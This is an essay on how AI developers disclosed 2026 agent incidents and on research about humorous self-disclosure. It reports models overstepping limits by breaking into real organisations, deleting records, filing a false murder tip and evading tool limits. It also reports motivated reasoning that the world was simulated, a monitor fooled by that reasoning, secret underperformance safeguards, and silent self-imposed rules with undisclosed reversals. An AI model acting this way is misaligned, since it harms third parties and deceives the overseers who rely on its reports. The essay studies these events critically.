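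Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in the test and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the real company's data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and one of those systems gave it a way into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a company unrelated to the test but stopped when it realised that the target was real, unlike Opus 4.7, which had carried on after realising the same thing.

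Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. It sent notice to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of them.

Anthropic published its report six days after discovering the break-ins, which is quick, but the earliest one dated from April. Members of Congress noted in a letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that it had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the company had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They also complained that Anthropic was unwilling to give them information they had requested.

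Anthropic might not have looked when it did without OpenAI's example. But OpenAI's disclosure gave outsiders no particular reason to suspect Claude, and Anthropic still had to decide what to do with its findings. The story might have leaked, since Irregular and the victims Anthropic had reached also knew by 27 July, but those victims knew only because Anthropic had told them. Anthropic's report was therefore close to an unprompted admission of a serious failure.

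In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, which the July review had missed. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that was preparing to investigate the other three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also mentioned a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

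### The police tip and the visa forms

Anthropic then looked for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data the owners had restricted, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

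In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

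CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes a police statement that gives the dates. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The first two dates came from Anthropic, which also told the police that it planned to publish its report that Friday, 9 October. The police released their statement first.

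Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department. A spokesman said the department did not process them because they were all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

The dates of the applications are uncertain. PJ Media's opinion article *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 were filed in August 2025 and one in May 2026. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) says they were filed in May and August 2026. Neither source is strong, but PJ Media's dates are more specific and are attributed to an official. If they are right, most of the applications went unnoticed for over a year.

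| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected learned of it | When the developer published | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack by 16 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 27 July, except for one that Anthropic had not yet reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
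| An early Claude Opus 4.6 commits a fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police, earlier the same day |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, or May and August 2026 | Late September, according to the White House | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the State Department | Unclear; the press identified the department |

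Anthropic was much slower to notice its failures than to report them. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine more days to tell the police. Slow discovery is a fault in monitoring rather than honesty, but even a candid developer can't report failures it misses because it doesn't check its records.

The police statement is weak evidence that anyone forced Anthropic to disclose the incident, because the police learned of the tip from Anthropic. But without the statement, the public might not have known which department was involved. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic named the department only to record that the department had identified itself. Anthropic said it withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

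OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was more clearly prompted, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. OpenAI still deserves some credit if Hugging Face could not have identified the attacker by itself.

OpenAI's record of reporting incidents on government websites is also mixed. The Insider, a Russian news site, says OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, among others. But an outside research lab, Transluce, rather than OpenAI, reported a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

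### How the tone differs from the shop posts

Anthropic refers to the models in these reports as Claude or by their product names, and gives none of them a nickname like Claudius. The July post has no jokes. The closest the September report comes to whimsy is a diagram of a small, boxy robot under a glass dome.

Some of the material could have been funny. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It tried and failed several times to find money for a phone number. In October, Search Engine Journal described another test in which Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted the form several times because it kept expecting another confirmation page.

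These mistakes are about as silly as the shop agent's promise to deliver snacks in a blazer. Anthropic described them plainly, presumably because people outside the company had suffered or might have. That was tactful, and it suggests that the jokes in the shop posts were a choice rather than Anthropic's usual way of writing about odd behavior. But it also means that Anthropic presents the agent as a memorable character when a failure is harmless and identifies it by a version number when the failure is harmful.

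Anthropic also used milder wording than the press and the White House did. In July it wrote of "incidents" and "unauthorized access", while the Associated Press ran the headline *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). In October Anthropic described "unintended model actions". The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI safety, called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

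The sharpest disagreement was about harm. Anthropic wrote that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" and reminded the company that unsolved murders involve grieving families.

Both statements are defensible. The tip did no known damage to an investigation, but Anthropic can take little credit for that, because the police run the spam filter and vet the tips. The harmful software from the earlier break-in was online for only about an hour because the site's security systems removed it. In both cases Anthropic was relying on strangers' precautions without knowing it. The shop's failures also did little damage for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment, but there Anthropic had set the limits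 itself.

In its posts about the shop, Anthropic had blamed most of the mistakes on missing tools and instructions. In July, it gave a similar explanation for the break-ins, calling them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It meant that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests, not in what the model was inclined to do. The Decoder summarised this as blaming human error.

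Anthropic also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's. Its models had used a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic had found the problem itself, and its newest model had stopped on its own. The comparison favored Anthropic over a direct competitor, although Anthropic also praised OpenAI for publishing.

### What Anthropic corrected in September

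Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation. It had accepted that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It thought the models' reasoning had been biased, because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they had been reckless, because they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm.

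Anthropic based the new account partly on experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence the model could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unmistakable, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the run's history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise the results as signs of a real system.

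In July, Anthropic had drawn attention to the research model that stopped its attack, which was the most reassuring detail in its account. But when Anthropic restarted that model from points in its run, the model usually continued the attack. According to the September report's summary of the incidents, Opus 4.7 had both downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from the company it attacked, though the July post had left out the deletion.

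Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after their output described the environment as simulated, which was correct this time. It also admitted that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

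This correction is stronger evidence of candor than the original disclosure. Anthropic had already published an explanation that protected its product and that few outsiders could have tested. It replaced that explanation with one in which it blamed the model and identified failures in its own safety checks. It also released the full record of the Mythos 5 run for others to study. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic had good reason to correct its mistakes because METR was about to audit the records, but Anthropic had itself invited METR to do so.

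The correction also shows a drawback of fast disclosure. Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to publish quickly. Readers who saw only the July coverage were left with an explanation the company no longer fully accepts.

Anthropic's September report also compares the break-ins to Fable 5's price-fixing in a vending machine business test. The price-fixing was far less harmful, but Anthropic cites it as an earlier, milder case of the same kind of biased reasoning.

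### Outside investigators

No independent investigators examined the shop experiments, but the break-ins led to more formal scrutiny. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own the same day.

METR's report added facts that a short announcement would have missed. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. In his first comments on the attack, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had been trying to get the answers to its test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

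Anthropic's agreement with METR gave the investigators access to records from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, who could share confidential information. It was initially set to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. This is a much better check than having a reporter test an AI-run fridge, because the investigators could look for failures that Anthropic had not chosen to show them.

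The October report had no such check when it came out. Rijo observes that Anthropic wrote the report, ran the investigation and made the product. Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many records it had searched or how often the behavior occurred. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the false tip was a rare event or a common one that usually went unnoticed. The review was still under way, and Anthropic promised to report further cases. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

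### Credit for the disclosures

Someone who trusts these developers more because of their disclosures can point to the criticism and legal trouble that followed. Anthropic's disclosure drew a critical letter from members of Congress and a rebuke from a police department. OpenAI's failure led to a lawsuit from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. An OpenAI spokesman told ABC News that the attack was a serious incident but that the suit was "completely without merit". A developer that only wanted to seem likeable would be unlikely to have chosen this publicity.

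The order of events gives skeptics some reason to doubt that the companies disclosed these failures purely on principle. OpenAI admitted responsibility after its victim had announced the attack, and Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI's admission. By the time Anthropic published the October report, its earlier disclosures had led people to expect more, so staying silent would have been harder. Willison had called the break-ins "something of a pattern" as early as July. Companies also publish when they fear discovery, and outsiders often can't tell which motive led to a disclosure.

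Fear alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic reported the first three break-ins and issued its September correction, so both justify some extra trust. The October report justifies less because readers can check little of it. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face is weak evidence of candor, but OpenAI later allowed outsiders to investigate, which counts in its favor.

None of this credit comes from the shop stories. They may have given Anthropic practice in writing about failure, but a company could have disclosed the break-ins without ever publishing funny stories about its AI. OpenAI, which had no equivalent of Claudius, also disclosed a serious failure.

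On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that it was "not optional" to notify those affected by such incidents and repair any harm. PJ Media noted that the unit had not specified any penalties. If companies come to treat the demand as binding, telling a victim about an incident will be weaker evidence of candor than it was in July.

### The sabotage dispute of November 2026

A quarrel in late November suggested how much goodwill Anthropic had built up. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that it began when Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile mentions contract work as an engineer at Anthropic, claimed on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He was so annoyed that he had set up a tool to send such work to other companies' models.

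Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research when people used the model. He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Many Reddit users reported problems like Schirano's, and most seemed to think Anthropic was holding back potential competitors.

Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model for estimating people's IQ. Some readers found what he was building more disturbing than what he said Claude had done.

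On 27 November, Arbus wrote that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said Anthropic was working on the problem.

"Overcaution" makes the fault sound like too much of a good quality, as did Anthropic's earlier comparison of its shop agents to a friend who wants to be nice. The word may describe the motive accurately, but if Kozloski's account is correct, Claude appeared to agree to a change, then undid it without reporting that it had. A customer might object to that concealment even if they forgave the caution.

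Anthropic's earlier candor did not win it the benefit of the doubt from these users. Nobody Pearl quotes mentions the shop or the break-ins in the company's defense. The users did remember Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5, which had described safeguards that would make the model less effective at certain tasks without telling the user. After an angry reaction from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Screenshots of the card circulated again in November, and Arbus had to explain that it was out of date.

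Anthropic's own disclosure had therefore made the accusation more believable. That is uncomfortable for the company, but earned trust should work this way. The June card was evidence that Anthropic had once designed a model to underperform in secret, and users were right to take that into account. It did not prove that Anthropic was doing so again in November, and Arbus's explanation may well be true.

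One dispute can show very little about the value of candor. People who accepted Anthropic's explanation had less reason to post about it than people who were angry, and some of the complaints may have been about ordinary mistakes. Users' opinions of Anthropic also depended on its prices, products and rivalry with their own businesses. No one knows how they would have treated a company that had never admitted a failure, because they might have been even more suspicious of it or might have had no screenshots to share.

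## What experiments show about admitting a fault with a joke

Anthropic joked when it told the story of its shop but not when it described its models' break-ins. Experiments give some idea of how this difference in tone might matter, although participants judged job candidates, politicians and advertisements rather than AI developers. A comic failure story combines an admission with a joke, and the two may have different effects.

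### Breaking one's own bad news

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone makes their own wrongdoing public before anyone else can. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites nine earlier works, including Arpan and Pompper (2003), as evidence that people think better of a wrongdoer who does this than of one exposed by a third party. The confession need not include an apology or show remorse.

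In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a fictional anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some students learned about the donation from an oversight committee and others from Wallace. In some versions of his confession, he explained why he was confessing, how his team had found the donation, or both. The students then rated his trustworthiness, credibility and expertise from 1 to 9.

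When the researchers pooled the results with those of five similar experiments, both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible than a bare confession did, but no more expert. Students who read how Wallace's team had found the donation also gave him 6.5 out of 9 for thinking carefully about the morality of the case, compared with 4.9 from those who read the bare confession.

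Anthropic's report on the July break-ins gave this kind of explanation by describing how the company had searched its test records. The experiments suggest that readers would give the company credit for that. They are less relevant to the shop, because they mostly compare confessing a fault with having someone else expose it. Nobody was about to expose the tungsten cubes, so Anthropic was choosing between confessing and staying silent.

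Wallace may not have deserved the extra trust, either. He said he was confessing because he didn't want to break the public's trust, but a dishonest politician could easily say the same.

The benefit may also depend on readers not thinking about why a company is confessing. *Weathering the crisis* (2016), a study of companies that announce their own crises ("stealing thunder"), found that the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Someone who has just read Ploum's complaint that the vending machine story was "pure advertising" would be well aware of that intent.

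### Why a failure is funny

Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010 that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time, an idea called the benign violation theory. *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016), a dissertation that McGraw supervised, illustrates the theory with a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers. The video is funny because cats aren't supposed to attack children and these children are unhurt.

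The blazer episode fits the theory well. A language model that claims it can wear clothes has gone badly wrong, but the worst possible result was that someone didn't get a snack. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police was also a made-up account of its own actions in the real world, but it isn't funny because it concerned an unsolved murder.

The theory doesn't explain why readers see a failure as harmless. They may laugh at the blazer because they have correctly noticed that nobody was hurt, in which case laughing doesn't change their view of the risk. Or the comic telling may persuade them that the failure was harmless, and it might do so even when the failure caused harm.

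Schiro's experiments with public-service advertisements give some support to the second possibility. She found that an attempt at humor made a serious message seem more trivial even when people didn't find it funny. If she is right, people only have to notice that someone is joking for the joke to change how serious something seems.

Mood may matter as well. Schiro cites earlier experiments in which people in a good mood rated their own risk of illness or a car accident lower than people in a bad mood did, so any cheerful story might lower a reader's estimate of a danger. But she cites evidence that amusement also has effects of its own. In one experiment, amused people were much more willing to sacrifice strangers in moral dilemmas than people who had been moved by an example of goodness.

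### Job candidates who joke about their weaknesses

The experiments most relevant to comic failure stories are about people who admit their own faults. *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2019) reports five such experiments.

The first experiment took place in a classroom, and the analysis covers 188 people in 11 sessions. Participants wrote short recommendations for a university writing center and expected to read them aloud. An actor posing as a participant read one that began either with a serious admission, "I do not write well", or with a joking one, "I don't write good", followed by more bad grammar and then "But seriously". On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated the joking actor 6.0 for warmth and 5.7 for competence, and the serious actor 5.3 and 4.9. They also gave the joking actor slightly more points towards being leader of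 their group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 302 people recruited online read about a job interview. When asked for a weakness, the candidate either said he couldn't think of one, admitted to a poor memory, or admitted to a poor memory and then asked what the question was. Willingness to hire him was 3.6 after the first answer, 4.2 after the second and 5.1 after the joke. The comparison favored the joke, because only the people who read it were told that the manager and the candidate both laughed.

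The other three experiments tested whether people believed the admission. Bitterly and Schweitzer thought a joke might lead listeners to think the speaker wanted to entertain them more than inform them, and so to doubt the serious statement next to it. They recruited 302 people for an experiment about a chef whose food lacked seasoning, 600 for one about a chef who couldn't cook Italian food, and 402 for one about a candidate who was bad at geometry and wanted to be either an architect or a vet. Each joke was a small pun. For example, the chef who couldn't cook Italian food said he felt like an "imPASTA" in the joke version and an imposter in the plain version.

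The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, first for the plain admission and then for the one with the pun.

| The admission | Belief in the weakness | Warmth | Competence | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chef's food lacks seasoning when he is in a rush | 4.20 → 3.22 | 5.00 → 5.67 | 4.55 → 5.24 | 3.88 → 4.76 |
| A chef can't make Italian food | 5.69 → 4.68 | 4.69 → 5.44 | 4.00 → 4.78 | 3.63 → 4.23 |
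| A would-be architect struggles with geometry | 4.96 → 4.32 | 4.72 → 5.14 | 3.94 → 4.38 | 3.11 → 3.48 |
| A would-be vet struggles with geometry | 4.48 → 3.82 | 5.05 → 5.44 | 4.56 → 5.03 | 4.04 → 4.65 |

The pun lowered belief in the weakness every time, by between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Every other rating went up, although the rise in willingness to hire the architect was too small to be sure of. The pun also didn't make up for a weakness that mattered to the job, since people were still less willing to hire the joking architect than the vet who admitted the same weakness plainly.

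Bitterly and Schweitzer conclude that the joke helped largely because people believed the admission less. When they adjusted for how much people believed the weakness was real, the pun's effect on perceived competence nearly disappeared for the first chef and fell by about half for the second.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether the candidate was telling the truth. They asked how well he could season his food, cook Italian food or do math, and counted a high rating as disbelief. They asked this after participants had rated his warmth and competence, so someone who liked the candidate might have rated all his abilities more highly without doubting his word. The experiments show fairly clearly that a joke makes an admitted fault count for less, but they don't show why it does.

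Either explanation is a problem for the view that funny failure stories earn trust. If a joke makes people doubt the fault, they think well of the speaker because they have discounted what he told them. If it works by charm, they think better of his cooking for reasons unrelated to how he cooks.

Anthropic gave readers more than a single sentence about the shop. It published prices, messages and a chart of the losses, so few readers could have concluded that Claude was good at selling tungsten. They might more easily have doubted the serious passages near the funny ones. Bitterly and Schweitzer warn that a joke can reduce a speaker's credibility on other claims made close to it, and Anthropic put most of the warnings in its first post right after the blazer episode.

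The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic's forecast that AI middle managers were coming, which would make the jokes worse advertising than Ploum supposed. But the experiments tested only admissions of weakness made together with a joke. A reader may take a warning seriously if it comes a paragraph later, in a different tone.

### Funny advertisements about serious problems

A joke might also make the problem itself seem less serious. McGraw told CU Connections, a University of Colorado publication, that humor can suggest that something bad, such as texting while driving, is "not a serious problem".

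McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach tested this in *Not a Problem* (2015), using pairs of public-service advertisements on the same subject, one funny and one not. People who saw the funny one thought it less important to solve the problem. They then worked with a non-profit organisation that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. Its funny advertisements prompted fewer people to look for health information than a serious one did. This second result is particularly useful because it measures behaviour.

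Schiro's dissertation describes the twenty advertisements in the set. The funny one about drunk driving compares it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear. In the serious one, police tell a mother and child that the father is dead. The funny one about teenage pregnancy is a mock commercial for a ravaged-looking doll called Teen Mommy Darcy. In the serious one, Bristol Palin talks about the consequences of getting pregnant as a teenager.

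The advertisements in each of these pairs differ in much more than humor. A crying child might make drunk driving seem urgent whether or not a grizzly bear makes it seem trivial, so comparing the two advertisements can't show which one changed people's minds.

Schiro got a different result when she used the same advertisements again. She recruited 509 people online, dropped 18 who failed an attention check, and showed each of the others one advertisement. People who saw a funny advertisement rated the problem at 5.29 out of 7, compared with 5.32 for people who saw a serious one. The two groups were also about equally willing to do something about the problem, at 3.78 and 3.65 respectively.

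Schiro's explanation is that humor has two opposite effects. People liked the funny advertisements more (5.1 versus 4.5), and those who liked an advertisement tended to take the problem more seriously. After four experiments, she concluded that humor trivialises a message, but that a very funny advertisement can make up for this because people like it. She thought humor could still be worth using because funny advertisements may reach more people.

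Her evidence that liking an advertisement helps is partly correlational, and people who already care about pet adoption will probably like an advertisement about it. The benefit also seems less likely to carry over to stories about AI. Someone who likes an advertisement against drunk driving may be more open to its single message. Someone who enjoys a story about a shop run by Claude may feel warmer towards Anthropic, but has no obvious reason to worry more about AI agents. Liking the story might then add to the trivialising effect instead of cancelling it.

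Complaints are more like failure stories than advertisements are, because they describe something that has gone wrong. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) used online reviews and social media posts in six studies and found that joking helped people who wanted to warn others, entertain them or make a good impression. But Schiro describes research on the same subject in which funny complaints got less sympathy and less compensation than serious ones, because the humor made the problem seem harmless. A joke might therefore help a developer that wants people to enjoy a story and pass it on, but it might not help one that wants them to demand better safeguards.

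Schiro, however, cites researchers who think humor can make a frightening subject safe enough for people to consider. Someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe unbearable might be willing to read about a confused AI shopkeeper and learn something about agents. Nautilus' *A Scientist Walks Into a Bar* describes a review of research on science communication, which found that humor almost always improved communication and did not make scientists seem less trustworthy. But those scientists were mostly explaining their findings, whereas a developer that jokes about its own product's failures has something to excuse.

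### When a joke offends

In Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments, participants found candidates' joking admissions about as appropriate as plain ones with the same content. But the puns were mild and the candidates' faults hadn't harmed anyone, so a developer can't count on the same reaction.

*Risky Business* (Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2017) reports eight experiments on humor and status. Successful jokes raised the teller's status because they made the teller seem confident and competent. Unsuccessful jokes, such as inappropriate ones, could lower it, even though people still thought the teller was confident. A company whose joke fails might therefore seem confident but still lose respect.

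A weak joke can also be worse than none. In Schiro's first experiment, people who rated a funny advertisement below about 2.7 out of 7 for humor liked it less than the average serious one. Schiro suggests that a failed joke about a sensitive subject seems in poor taste.

For a company in trouble, it also matters whether the accusation is true. *Humour as a double-edged sword in response to crises versus rumours* (2018), a study of companies' funny replies on social media, treats true and false accusations separately. The distinction fits the benign violation theory. A joke can make an absurd, false rumor look silly because the company has done nothing wrong. But if the company has hurt someone, the joke treats a real injury as harmless, and the victim is unlikely to see it that way.

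The November dispute about Claude and machine-learning research shows how hard it can be to tell which case applies. Anthropic considered the accusation of deliberate sabotage untrue, but some of its customers thought Claude had ruined their work. A joke suited to a rumor would have insulted those customers, and Anthropic's spokesperson replied seriously.

The shop was much easier to joke about. Its customers worked for Anthropic, had provoked many of the failures, and had received free goods. SpaceX likewise joked about damage to its own rockets in its film of exploding boosters. In both cases, the company making the joke had also borne most of the loss.

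### From job candidates to AI developers

These results may not apply to Anthropic. In most of the experiments on admissions, people admitted their own faults. Anthropic was describing the faults of an agent it had built, so readers could laugh at Claudius without thinking about Anthropic.

The joke in the experiments was also a separate sentence, which the researchers could remove. Anthropic could have told the blazer story with fewer jokes, but part of the comedy would have remained because the failure itself is funny. Even a completely dry account would say that a language model promised to deliver snacks while wearing a red tie.

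Participants also gave their ratings within minutes of reading one short message, and many were online workers paid about 30 cents to imagine a job interview. People who follow AI have read about Claudius repeatedly since June 2025, often in journalists' words, and have also read about break-ins and a false murder tip. A pun's effect on a first impression could fade quickly among people who have so much other information. It could also build up if each new story about Claudius failing as a shopkeeper confirmed the last.

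The candidates' listeners also only had to decide whether to hire them. A reader of a failure story might come to like the developer more, but also trust its agents less and worry less about AI in general. None of these experiments included the separate questions needed to measure each of these effects.

### One agent failure, told two ways

A suitable experiment would use two write-ups of the same failure. One good choice is the episode in which Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up, because it is funny but could have been serious. Both write-ups should have the same facts, length and explanation of the cause, but one would read like an incident report and the other would have the jokes and tone of Anthropic's posts. The researchers should check with a separate group that readers find the second clearly funnier.

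They should also vary the harm. In half the accounts, someone would notice the mistake before any money was lost, and in the other half, several customers would lose $500 each. This would help answer the question that the benign violation theory leaves open. If the comic version made the agent seem less dangerous even when customers had lost money, the joke would be making the failure seem harmless. If it did so only when nobody had lost anything, the joke would seem to depend on readers already seeing the failure as harmless.

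Some participants should read ordinary company news with no failure in it, so that the researchers can tell whether either of the two ways of admitting a fault is better for the developer than silence. Another group should read a pleasant story that isn't funny, to separate the effect of humor from that of a good mood.

The developer should be fictional, because people already have opinions about Anthropic. An experiment could also vary the developer's reputation, since a joke may sound very different from a developer with a history of accidents than from one with a clean record. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, gave companies a good or bad reputation before a crisis to test whether reputation changed how much they benefited from breaking the news themselves.

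The measures would have to keep apart several things that the earlier experiments ran together:

| What to measure | How to measure it | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the failure | Ask whether the account is true, separately from how capable the agent is | Whether a joke makes people doubt an admission or only excuse it |
| Liking and trust | Ask how likeable the developer is, and whether people would believe its next safety report | Whether humor builds trust or only affection |
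| Perceived risk | Ask how likely a similar agent is to lose a large sum if it pays a company's suppliers for a year | Whether the joke makes the danger seem smaller |
| Support for oversight | Ask about independent audits and compulsory incident reports | Whether amusement weakens the demand for rules |
| Curiosity | Offer a link to the full technical report and record who opens it | Whether funny stories lead people to serious material |
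| Reliance | Let people keep a small bonus or have the agent try to increase it | Whether what people say about trust matches what they do |

The experiment would need about 390 readers for each account to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two accounts. Detecting a change of that size in the joke's effect when customers lost money would require about twice as many readers for each of the four accounts, or more than 3,000 in total. The effects in Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments were two or three times as large as 0.2 standard deviations, but a pun in an imaginary interview probably has more influence than the tone of a detailed report.

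Two weeks later, the researchers should ask the same people again, after telling half of them that the developer has fixed the fault and the other half that the fault has got worse. If the bad news affected readers of the comic account less than readers of the plain one, the jokes would have given the developer goodwill that doesn't depend on how its agents behave.

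## What a name and a personality do to liking and blame

A developer that reports a failure has to decide what to call the system that failed. Anthropic called its system Claudius and wrote about it as a shopkeeper rather than a pricing program. Readers may warm to a shopkeeper more easily than to a program. They may also blame Claudius for decisions that people at Anthropic made.

### Claudius as an employee

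Anthropic wrote that it chose the nickname Claudius only to distinguish the shop agent from more normal uses of Claude. But in its first post, Anthropic went well beyond a nickname. It gave the results under the heading "Claude's performance review" and concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". It also called the blazer episode an "Identity crisis" and described Claudius as "quite irked" with Andon Labs and later "alarmed".

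In the second post, Anthropic wrote about adding two more agents as if it were hiring them. One, Seymour Cash, "took on the role of the CEO with great enthusiasm", and the other, Clothius, designed the merchandise. Anthropic sometimes signalled that this language was figurative, putting "hire" in quotation marks when it introduced Clothius and calling Claudius's fingertips metaphorical.

Joanna Stern went further in *The Wall Street Journal*. Her article, in the copy published by *To Vima*, opens with a résumé for "Claudius Sennet", a surname that presumably plays on the model's name, Sonnet. The résumé lists its skills as "Generosity, persistence, total disregard for profit margins". When Andon Labs switched the agent off, the journalists said goodbye, and it told them its biggest dream was to prove that a digital agent could build something meaningful with humans. Stern wrote that Claudius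 lives on in the newsroom as a well-fed fish.

The writers did not invent all of this. The model produced the blazer and the dream, and it named its own business "Vendings and Stuff". But Anthropic supplied the job titles, and they affect what a reader thinks happened. In the second post, Anthropic says it gave Claudius a manager, describes the manager's leniency, and concludes that Seymour Cash "does not seem to have been the right executive for this business". In plain technical terms, the passage might read:

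Anthropic set up a second agent, running on the same model as the first, to set sales targets and rule on requests to be lenient with customers. The second agent approved about eight times as many requests as it refused. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Having the model check itself may have cost the shop money.

The plain version leaves out the joke and the unsuitable executive. In it, the company designed a check with an obvious weakness, whereas Anthropic's version makes the company seem unlucky with an appointment. Anthropic didn't hide the weakness, so a careful reader gets both versions, but the story of the bad boss is much easier to retell.

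Anthropic's joke about expanding to New York and London has a similar effect. Anthropic added those shops because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, but the joke ends with "Not so for Claudius", as if the agent had decided to expand.

Describing an agent without treating it as a character has drawbacks too. "Claudius threatened to find another restocking service" is shorter and clearer than a description of the text a model generated, and a company that deals with agents needs to know that they may send threats. The character misleads readers mainly when it hides a decision that people made.

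### The pratfall effect

Stern asks whether readers would be more forgiving of the résumé if they learned that Claudius was an AI agent. Psychologists have long studied when people forgive another person's blunder. In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) had male students at the University of Minnesota listen to recordings of an actor posing as a quiz contestant. The contestant was either very good at difficult questions or mediocre, and in some recordings he spilled coffee. The spill made the good contestant more likeable and the mediocre one less so. The usual explanation is that very able people can seem distant, and a mistake makes them seem more human.

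Claude could resemble either contestant. A programmer who uses it every day already thinks it is capable, and may find it endearing that it can't price a metal cube. Someone who suspects that AI is mostly hype may take the failure as confirmation. The stories could therefore make Claude more likeable to its admirers and less likeable to everyone else.

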